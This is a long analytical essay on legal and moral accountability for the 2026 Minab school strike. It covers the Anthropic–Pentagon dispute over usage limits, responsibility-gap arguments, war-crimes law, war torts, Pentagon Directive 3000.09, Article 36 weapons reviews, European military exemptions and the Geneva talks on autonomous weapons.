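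The courts gave different accounts of another incident. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would violate its terms. Lin found that an unnamed executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon the company had no objection.

The litigation was still going on in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive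 since 2018. Lin's injunction remained in force, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

### Whether a vendor should restrict an elected government's military

Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on. Such a case arose in 2022, when Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Whatever his reasons, a businessman had decided whether an ally of his own country could carry out an operation. If a military used ten suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses, its staff would also have to track which rules applied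 to which parts of a combined system.

One reason to let a vendor restrict how its product is used is that the vendor knows the product. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force how much weight a wing can carry, and nobody regards that as a veto over strategy. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was largely a similar judgment about its product's limits, although its objection to surveillance depended more on values. Elected officials also keep control because they can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and Lawfare, an American site on national security law, reports that Musk's company xAI quickly agreed to supply its model without restrictions.

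"All lawful uses" would also be a more reassuring standard if the law restricted military AI more. Lyngaas reports that the law places no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military may use AI. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate." OpenAI announced that its Pentagon deal bans autonomous weapons, but according to Lawfare the published terms apply only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, and Hegseth can rewrite the policy.

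The timing of a restriction matters, because a supplier that states its limits before signing leaves the government free to choose another, while one that can withdraw a service during a battle may leave soldiers with no alternative. Anthropic put its limits in writing before signing, but the real-time phone call that Michael described would have come close to allowing a withdrawal mid-battle. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the law did not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. The government's freedom to stop buying Claude is hard to dispute, but forbidding unrelated companies to deal with Anthropic, as Hegseth first did, is much harder to justify as a way of protecting military operations.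 If every capable vendor insisted on the same limits, the government could no longer choose another supplier, and Congress would have a much stronger reason to decide the matter itself.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have prevented the Minab strike as officials have described it. People reviewed and approved the target, so the strike was not autonomous warfare, and Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude. The most public dispute about AI contracts in 2026 was over what the military may use a model for. A clause about showing officers the date of a satellite picture would have been more relevant to how the children at Minab died, though it would have attracted far less attention.

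## Whether anyone can be guilty of a machine-assisted mistake

A family that wins a lawsuit against a software company gets money, but many families also want a court to find somebody guilty. Some philosophers argue that when a machine makes the fatal choice, there may be nobody to convict. For criminal lawyers, though, there are plenty of suspects after a strike like the one on the Minab school, but most war crimes require a state of mind that people who make honest mistakes don't have.

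### Sparrow's argument

The best-known case for a responsibility gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft run by an AI that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument has five steps:

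1. A just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills. An army that kills without this treats its enemies like vermin.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer. If they warned that the machine might attack wrong targets, the military took on that risk. A machine that learns will also do things its makers could neither predict nor control, and nobody blames parents for what their grown children do.
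3. The commander cannot fairly answer either, once the machine really chooses its own targets, because her orders no longer determine what it does.
4. The machine cannot answer, because holding someone responsible means being able to punish them, and a machine does not suffer.
5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that would make this the normal case.

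Sparrow's reason for excusing the programmers is weaker than it looks, because a company can measure how often its software mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher even if it cannot predict which lorry. A company that skipped the tests or hid the results is to blame, however independently the machine behaves. Sparrow allows for this, since he excuses only programmers who were not negligent.

He also concedes that an officer who fires long-range artillery answers for shells that land in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk when she fired. He thought the same about the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. A more intelligent machine does not seem to change this. Suppose a drone misidentifies one vehicle in fifty, and an officer sends it over a road full of farm traffic. She has made a bad decision before the drone picks any target, and she can answer for that decision without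 answering for the drone's choice. If she had good reason to think the road was empty, she may be blameless, just as a gunner in her place would be.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison partly weakens his argument, because international law punishes the adults who recruit children and send them to fight. In its first conviction, in 2012, the International Criminal Court found the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty of doing this. A court could similarly blame an officer for using a machine that nobody could control.

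Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. A minister who signed such a "blank check" could fairly lose his job over a massacre. Prison would be much harder to justify, because agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty.

Few people would blame the drone itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects as incoherent the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. That may be too hasty, since children make their own decisions without being fully responsible for them. But nobody has shown that current weapons make decisions in this way, so for now the people who build and use them remain the obvious candidates for blame.

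Sparrow doubts that decision-support software avoids the problem just because a person formally decides. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar signals into icons marked as friend or foe, and asks whether we can still blame the pilot if an icon is wrong. Like anyone who acts on another person's report, the pilot has a good excuse if he had no reason to doubt the icon and no way to check it. In that case, investigators should look at whoever tested the display or left him without a way to check. When a person makes the decision, then, the argument is about what he knew or could have found out rather than what he controlled.

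Sparrow considers each candidate separately, but several people can be fully responsible for the same death. If three men push a car off a cliff onto a house, each is guilty of the whole crime. The case is harder when a dozen people each make a small, forgivable mistake, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab strike happened roughly this way. Forgivable mistakes do not add up to make anyone guilty, but they may show that whoever ran the organisation should have noticed how easily such mistakes combine.

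### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow worries that nobody can fairly take the blame, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) raises the concern that it will fall on the wrong person. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure he had little power to prevent. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

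One of her examples is Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators judged its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a pipe.

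Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who were more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They raised the nose so far that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time they lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again.

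Blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story broke, and that the technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong.

She writes about public blame, not legal liability, and one can occur without the other. After the Vincennes shootdown, the Pentagon attributed the mistake to the crew but punished none of them. The case of the Patriot officer who set off an unintended launch in 2003 fits her account better, because an Army board recommended a reprimand.

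Operators are sometimes at fault. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. But in a targeting case, investigators may concentrate too much on whoever left the clearest trace. An approval carries an officer's name and the time, while the decision to give staff days instead of weeks to review the targets may have been made in a meeting that nobody recorded.

### An unlawful strike that is not a crime

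A state can break the law of war without anyone committing a war crime. For example, Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike* that the Geneva Conventions give prisoners of war the right to keep musical instruments. A camp commander who confiscates their guitars breaks the law, but no war crimes statute seems to cover it.

Rona thinks the Minab strike almost certainly breached the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and calls the strike a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says that relying on years-old data about a fixed building is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. It also raises a question about the minutes after the first missile, when the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room that the second missile then hit. If anyone could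 have checked the target again between the missiles, failing to do so might be a separate breach.

Boothby (2026), a retired lawyer for Britain's Royal Air Force, is more cautious in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*. He says the strike appears to have breached the ban on attacking civilian objects, but that investigators must judge the planners by the information available to them at the time. He also thinks Iran clearly broke its own duty to protect civilians by placing a school so close to a base. Even if he is right about Iran, American forces still had to check their target.

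The United States might dispute that there was any breach at all. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, notes that under the Pentagon's law of war manual, poor judgment that leads to a mistaken strike does not by itself violate the duty of precautions.

The breach is widely recognized outside the Pentagon, but it is not automatically a crime. Rona, who worked on the International Criminal Court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters deliberately left out the duty to take precautions because they thought the standard too vague to justify punishing anyone.

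A failure to check can still help to prove another crime. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She adds that the failure at Minab was so apparent that targeting staff could hardly deny that they either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one. Her claim about Minab is stronger than the public evidence supports. Anyone who looked at a recent picture would have seen the playground, but nobody has shown that the people who approved the strike looked at one.

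### Intent, mistake and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted to mean that it is virtually certain. Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists, such as that a building is a school.

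Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused only if it removes the state of mind that the crime requires. An officer who honestly believes he is bombing a naval depot does not intend to bomb a school, so his mistake excuses him. The belief does not have to be reasonable, although judges may refuse to believe that anyone held an absurd one. The uncomfortable result is that an officer who never looked at a recent picture has a better defence than one who looked and had doubts.

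A rule that also punished recklessness, the unjustified taking of a known risk, would partly correct this. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, collects the legal authorities for treating recklessness as enough for guilt. The main one is the 2003 judgment in the case of General Stanislav Galić, in which the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully". William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, spoke of "a high degree of recklessness". In April 2026, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States said that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless.

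Kumar acknowledges that experts disagree. The American military generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. The Rome Statute's wording is also stricter than the Yugoslav tribunal's, and according to Just Security, even gross negligence is not enough under the statute.

The choice of test matters especially for someone who approves a long list. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 1,000 buildings, knowing that each has an independent 1% chance of having become civilian. He is 99% sure that any one building is military. But the chance that all 1,000 are military is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, so he can be virtually certain that he will hit at least one civilian building.

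A prosecutor could argue that a commander who orders strikes on a list of buildings, knowing that some of them are civilian, meets even the Rome Statute's test. The defence would answer that the crime is directing a particular attack at a civilian object, and that he did not believe any particular building on the list was civilian. The defence's reading fits the wording better, but it would let a commander accept any number of mistaken strikes as long as he didn't know which ones they would be. The same argument would arise over Lavender if, as Israeli officers say, the army knew that about a tenth of the people the system marked were not militants.

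If recklessness were enough for guilt, judges would ask whether the risk was justified. A commander facing launchers that were about to fire would have a much stronger justification than one who bombed a building that had stood for decades.

### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies a "should have known" test to military commanders for crimes by forces under their effective control. The test for civilian superiors, such as a defence minister, is more lenient because they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Just Security applies the "consciously disregarded" test to commanders as well, which understates a general's legal risk.

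Both tests still require a crime by subordinates, so honest mistakes below him protect even a commander who supervised badly.

Rona nevertheless thinks the people who set the policies behind the strike face more legal risk than those who carried it out. He suggests that prosecutors could use Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remarks about "maximum lethality" and "stupid rules of engagement" against Hegseth if they could show that this attitude changed the rules in a way that led to the strike. That would be hard to prove, and a charge of command responsibility would still need an underlying crime.

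### Which courts could try an American

| Court | Basis for jurisdiction | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | Iran could accept its jurisdiction by a declaration, as Ukraine did before joining | Neither country is a member, and a declaration could expose Iranian officials too |
| US court martial | Covers American service members anywhere | The military decides whether to bring charges |
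| US federal court | The War Crimes Act covers crimes by Americans abroad | The government must prosecute its own people |
| Courts in other countries | Universal jurisdiction, under which some states try war crimes committed anywhere | The suspect usually has to travel there, and the evidence is in the United States |
| Iranian courts | The strike happened in Iran | Washington would not hand anyone over |

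Rona sees no prospect of an American prosecution under the present administration. A later administration could still bring a case, because the War Crimes Act allows the death penalty for crimes that cause death, and American law sets no time limit for prosecuting offences punishable by death. A president could block this with a pardon, even before anyone is charged.

Rona also argues that American law is stricter here than the Rome Statute. The War Crimes Act covers violations of a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity. He reasons that if a school counts as one of these buildings, failing to take precautions is itself a crime. But the rule does not mention schools, and American courts tend to resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

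Military prosecutors have a different difficulty, because the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which governs American service members, contains no list of war crimes. They have to charge ordinary offences such as murder instead. Kumar quotes a former military lawyer, Brian Cox, who compares using murder or manslaughter charges for targeting mistakes to forcing a square peg through a round hole.

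Just Security proposes a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the code. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

### The analyst, the officer and the commander

Suppose in 2019 an analyst notices a new wall and a painted sports field at an Iranian base. She types a remark into a tool that does not feed the targeting database and moves on to the next site. She could not have intended or foreseen an attack that nobody had yet ordered, so she has not committed a war crime under any of these tests. If she is in uniform and her duties included correcting the database, she may have been derelict in her duty. But the usual time limit for a court-martial is five years, and the missiles strike seven years after she typed the remark. If she is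 a civilian employee, the military code normally does not apply to her.

She also did more than colleagues who later looked at the same site and wrote nothing. Her note makes her easy to identify, and punishing her would teach other analysts not to leave notes.

In 2026 an officer approves the building as a target. His screen labels it a naval facility and shows no warning. If he believes the label, his mistake of fact protects him from a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, and he is not reckless about a risk he does not notice. An order to strike a naval facility is not obviously unlawful, so he could not be expected to refuse it.

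Whether the officer was derelict is a closer question. According to Just Security, American doctrine requires targeting staff to confirm that data is current rather than accept an inherited label. If so, the officer failed in his duty, but so did the lawyers and planners who relied on the same entry. Bo would also look at whoever configured the software. She says such platforms let planners choose their data sources and can flag old data, so failing to set them up properly would itself breach the duty of precautions. The system used before Minab may not have worked this way, since Palantir reportedly built tools for re-checking intelligence only afterwards.

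A commander receives a list of 1,000 targets, 400 of which carry a warning that their records are overdue for review. His staff say a review would take two days, but he orders the strikes for that night. A prosecutor does not need to rely on command responsibility, because approving the list was the commander's own act.

Under the Rome Statute he would probably escape conviction, since he believed each target was military. Judges who accept recklessness as enough for guilt could well convict him, because he knew of a risk, had a way to reduce it and chose not to wait. His lawyers would say that the warnings did not identify any building as a school, and that a delay would have let Iranian launchers fire first. The prosecutor could reply that he could have struck the launchers immediately and waited two days to strike the fixed sites.

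A commander's reason for hurrying would matter a great deal. Straight Arrow News reports that, according to CNN's sources, commanders at Minab bypassed the warnings for "expediency". That could mean protecting American troops from an imminent attack, or just meeting a deadline. If a commander's duties included acting on the warnings, a court martial could convict him of dereliction without finding him reckless.

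### War torts

All these charges depend on what individuals knew, which bereaved families can rarely find out. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a form of accountability that doesn't depend on that knowledge. A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. Crootof argued that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations without any person acting intentionally or recklessly. In her view, nobody should go to prison for those violations, but the state that used the weapon should pay.

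*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) extended the idea to armed conflict in general, proposing that states pay for civilian harm whether or not the attack was lawful. Under existing law, a state owes reparation only for unlawful acts, and generally to another state rather than to the victims. In 2022, for example, the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct during a war there. The court did not explain how it had reached the figure, and one judge criticized such sums as arbitrary.

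Crootof compares war to keeping a dog or putting on a fireworks show. These activities are legal, but people may still have to pay if someone gets hurt. A state can afford to pay, can spread the cost among its taxpayers and is well placed to prevent the harm. If victims didn't have to prove fault, they would not need the target file. She has left open whether some claims should still require proof that the state was careless.

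A rough calculation shows how requiring states to pay for civilian deaths could encourage care. Suppose an unchecked target has a 1% chance of being civilian, a mistaken strike kills ten people, and the state pays $200,000 for each death, close to what the United States paid per passenger for flight 655. The expected cost of skipping the check is 0.01 × 10 × $200,000 = $20,000, far more than it costs to have an analyst spend ten minutes on it. But skipping the check for 13,000 targets has an expected cost of $260 million, which a government at war might choose to pay. Crootof herself doubts that the scheme would directly make states more careful.

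The legal scholar Haim Abraham makes the main objections in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023). He argues that in peacetime people must put up with only small harms, such as a bump on a crowded platform, whereas war permits some terrible ones. If an attacker has to pay for civilian deaths that the proportionality rule allows, the law both permits those deaths and treats them as a wrong. He also criticises Crootof for not settling whether victims could claim for themselves or would depend on their governments, which might drop the claim for political reasons.

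His first objection is weaker if the payment is insurance rather than damages for a wrong, and he accepts that a separate no-fault scheme could work on that basis. Fairness between the warring states is harder to secure. A country repelling an invasion would owe money for every civilian it accidentally killed in doing so. Ronen warns more generally in *Avoid or compensate?* that liability without fault would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war.

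Somewhere to bring a claim may matter more to the families in Minab than a new rule. Human Rights Watch points out that the United States already owes full reparation if the strike breached the duty of precautions, but no court has made it pay. States sometimes create a special commission for claims from one war, but Crootof (2023) argues in *Implementing War Torts* that these commissions mostly help politically popular victims. She wants a permanent route to compensation, though the United States would have to agree to join it.

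A no-fault system could pay the families without establishing why the school was on the target list. The families would not have to wait years for a secret file, but a court would lose one of the few reasons it might have to order the Pentagon to disclose it.

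## Rules made in advance, and the laws that exempt the military

Compensation comes only after someone has died, but governments also make rules meant to prevent such deaths. These include policies on weapons testing, legal reviews, general AI laws and a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. Most of these rules would not have covered the strike on the school in Minab, and those that did apply had little to do with an old database entry.

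### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon replaced it in January 2023, and Lyngaas reported in May 2026 that the 2023 version was still in effect, so it applied on the day of the Minab strike.

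The US Department of Defense's directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unguided bombs, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system.

The two rounds of senior approval, before development and before use, each take three officials. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first decision, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Before a weapon enters service, they must verify, among other things, that:

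- its operators can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force
- testers have assessed it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy's countermeasures
- operators can understand its controls and see what state it is in
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways
- somebody is monitoring changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could cause failures
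- lawyers have reviewed it.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks are also exempt, provided they target objects rather than people. This second exemption makes sense for missiles that arrive faster than anyone can react, but it appears to cover Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and that mode contributed to the death of an American pilot in 2003. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

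Testing continues after a weapon enters service. Each software change must be checked to ensure it has not weakened critical safety features, and a major change may require retesting the whole system.

The directive's central requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately loose. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the word "appropriate" flexible and said that people need not control a weapon by hand if they decide how, when, where and why to use it. Some flexibility is reasonable, because the crew of a ship facing twenty missiles cannot approve every shot, while an officer hunting one truck near a town usually can. But reviewers have nothing to measure, so one could claim that an officer with ten seconds and an officer with an hour both exercised appropriate judgment.

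The directive gives several officials specific duties. The heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force must have weapons tested and certify that operators are trained. Regional commanders, such as the head of CENTCOM, must use each weapon as it was designed and approved to be used. Anyone who authorises or operates a weapon must take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. But the directive sets no penalty for failing in these duties and gives victims no way to enforce them.

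Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior reviews happen. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through one. After the 2023 update, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not discuss the process for any particular weapon. It may have kept its reviews secret, or few weapons may have needed one, partly because, as Just Security notes, doctrine alone can keep a weapon in the semi-autonomous category. The Pentagon could publish the number of reviews each year without naming any weapons.

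### Maven and the missile

Maven has no warhead, so it can fall outside the directive. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the related equipment that a weapon needs to operate, but a Tomahawk doesn't need Maven because it can fly to coordinates from any source. If engineers connected Maven to a launcher so that it could fire without an officer's approval, the combination would be an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would normally have to review it. As long as an officer approves each target, the directive does not require senior officials to examine the software.

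By contrast, a Tomahawk missile aimed at a chosen building is probably a semi-autonomous weapon, so the people who authorised the Minab strike had to take appropriate care. That duty adds little to what the law of war already required of them.

The directive's main aim, reducing "unintended engagements", also fits the Minab case badly. The directive defines these as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. At Minab the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, but the planners were wrong about what it was.

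If the Pentagon had applied the same standards to Maven, the requirement to monitor data inputs would have mattered most. A reviewer would have had to ask what an analyst sees when a record is overdue for an update. The reviewer might then have learned, before the war, that CENTCOM staff believed Maven would flag old intelligence, as officials later described. That would not necessarily have led anyone to the school's entry, which was one of thousands.

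The Pentagon uses too much software for three of its busiest officials to review every map and spreadsheet. A narrower rule could cover programs that propose or rank targets, or that show which sites are protected. More junior officials could do most of those reviews.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the centre of an argument in Washington about whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI.

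Trump's memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to it. It also requires rigorous testing, and contracts that prevent companies from disabling AI that troops depend on. Its accountability paragraph makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and Americans' privacy. The introduction mentions AI's potential to reduce harm to civilians, but the accountability paragraph does not cover foreigners killed by mistake.

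The memorandum also repealed President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and the guidance issued under it. That guidance came closer to covering Maven than the directive does. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested the AI rigorously and made trained staff responsible for the estimate. The guidance was apparently still in force on the day of the Minab strike, since Trump repealed it only in June. It would have mattered only if somebody had used AI to estimate casualties there, and even a well-tested program could have produced a badly wrong estimate if the building was entered as part of a naval base.

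The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April, raises the possibility of more autonomy than the military uses now. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter warns that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. Outsiders cannot check whether it still makes target vetting optional, which matters more in a case like Minab.

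Congress could put some of these rules into a statute, which a defense secretary could not waive or rewrite on his own. A Senate committee has taken up the subject, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers new weapons. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer, so a country that buys a foreign drone must do its own review. The article does not prescribe a procedure, require an independent reviewer or oblige anyone to publish the result.

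More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

Lawyers can disagree about whether Article 36 covers decision-support systems. It seems better to read it as covering software that proposes which buildings to bomb, because such software affects who dies, and an army that adopts it has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. A program that only displays a map looks more like office equipment than a means of warfare. Platforms like Maven do both, and this reading doesn't settle whether Article 36 covers them.

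Article 36 dates from a time when most weapons, such as artillery shells, stayed the same after lawyers had approved them. Engineers may now retrain an image classifier several times within a year of its approval. Under the American directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what officials approved.

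Small changes can add up to a substantial one. Suppose each monthly update changes how a classifier labels 1% of vehicles, a different 1% each time. After two years, the program labels 24% of vehicles differently from the version the lawyers reviewed. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each update with the last version they approved, not with the previous month's. They could also decide in advance that any update that mistakes more than, say, one farm lorry in 500 for a launcher must come back to them.

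A full review of every update would be too slow for some weapons. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to speed up reviews of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials who refuse a request must sign an explanation. The hurry is understandable, since soldiers without a defence against drones may die waiting for approval. But 10 days may be very little time to review a program that learns from data, and having to justify a refusal puts some pressure on reviewers to approve.

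An Article 36 legal review would almost certainly have cleared the missile used at Minab, because a Tomahawk can hit a military target accurately. The review covers whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not whether a particular target is lawful. A review of Maven might have helped if the lawyers had studied how staff used it with old records. Retesting Maven after updates would not have been enough, because the building could have become a school without any change to the software.

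### The European exemptions

The two main general laws on AI in Europe, which might otherwise set rules for testing and record-keeping, exclude the military. Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. The exemption therefore covers private contractors as well as armies. Because of the word "exclusively", if a company sells the same platform to an army and a police force, the police version has to comply.

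The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. It exempts defence in a single sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The wording closely follows the organisation's founding statute of 1949, which kept defence out of its work. The convention is a little stricter about national security. Governments need not apply it to their security work, on the understanding that they still respect international law and democratic institutions.

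There are good arguments for these exemptions. EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The AI Act requires companies to give regulators technical documents and report serious incidents, and an enemy could use those documents and reports to learn where a system fails. The act is also mostly a product-safety law, designed to keep AI from harming people, whereas armies use some AI to kill enemy soldiers. The law of war already distinguishes lawful from unlawful killing, and a civilian regulator would have little experience applying it.

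But the law of war mostly regulates attacks, and it does not specify what a targeting program must record or how its makers must test it. The AI Act does so for the civilian uses it classes as high-risk. Those systems must keep logs, and their makers must enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. It is odd that a program for sorting job applications must meet these standards when one that ranks buildings for bombing does not have to.

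Secrecy is also a better reason for a separate inspector than for a complete exemption. The AI Act already puts some police and border-control systems in a part of its register that only certain authorities can see. Governments could do something similar for military software, using inspectors with security clearances. The main difficulty would be making those inspectors independent of the armed forces.

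Neither European law would have applied to the Minab strike even without its military exemption. The AI Act does not reach an American strike in Iran, its rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect in February 2026, and its list of high-risk uses does not include military targeting. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, but signing alone did not oblige it to comply. Logs of the kind the AI Act requires probably would not have stopped the missiles, but if the Pentagon had kept them, they could have shown whether an officer saw a warning about the school's record.

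### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding principles under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

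A group of government experts has since been drafting a more detailed text. A 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In early September 2026 the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours on the last day of a closed session getting several provisions removed, according to three people who spoke to The Washington Post. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, summarising the Post's report, lists the deletions:

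- a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike
- requirements that AI systems act predictably and reliably
- an obligation to take ethics into account when using such weapons.

Each delegation reportedly had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could respond. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said weak rules would in practice mean more civilian casualties and less accountability. Deleting some of the wording is defensible, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and a vague standard could cast doubt on ordinary ones. It is harder to justify not requiring a person to check a target before bombing it, except when defending against attacks too fast for anyone to check.

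The experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether these should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). About 100 states want a binding treaty. Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating one, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Ukraine is among the states that support a treaty or are open to one, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, even though both sides in the war it is fighting increasingly use autonomous weapons.

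The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules. The United States has long argued that the existing law of war is sufficient and that automation can make attacks more accurate. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American military leaders think the country may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has some reason to avoid a ban, especially since inspectors would struggle to tell from the outside whether a drone's software needs an operator.

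The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so a minority of states cannot block a resolution. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments but does not bind them.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran past four in the morning on the 21st. Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

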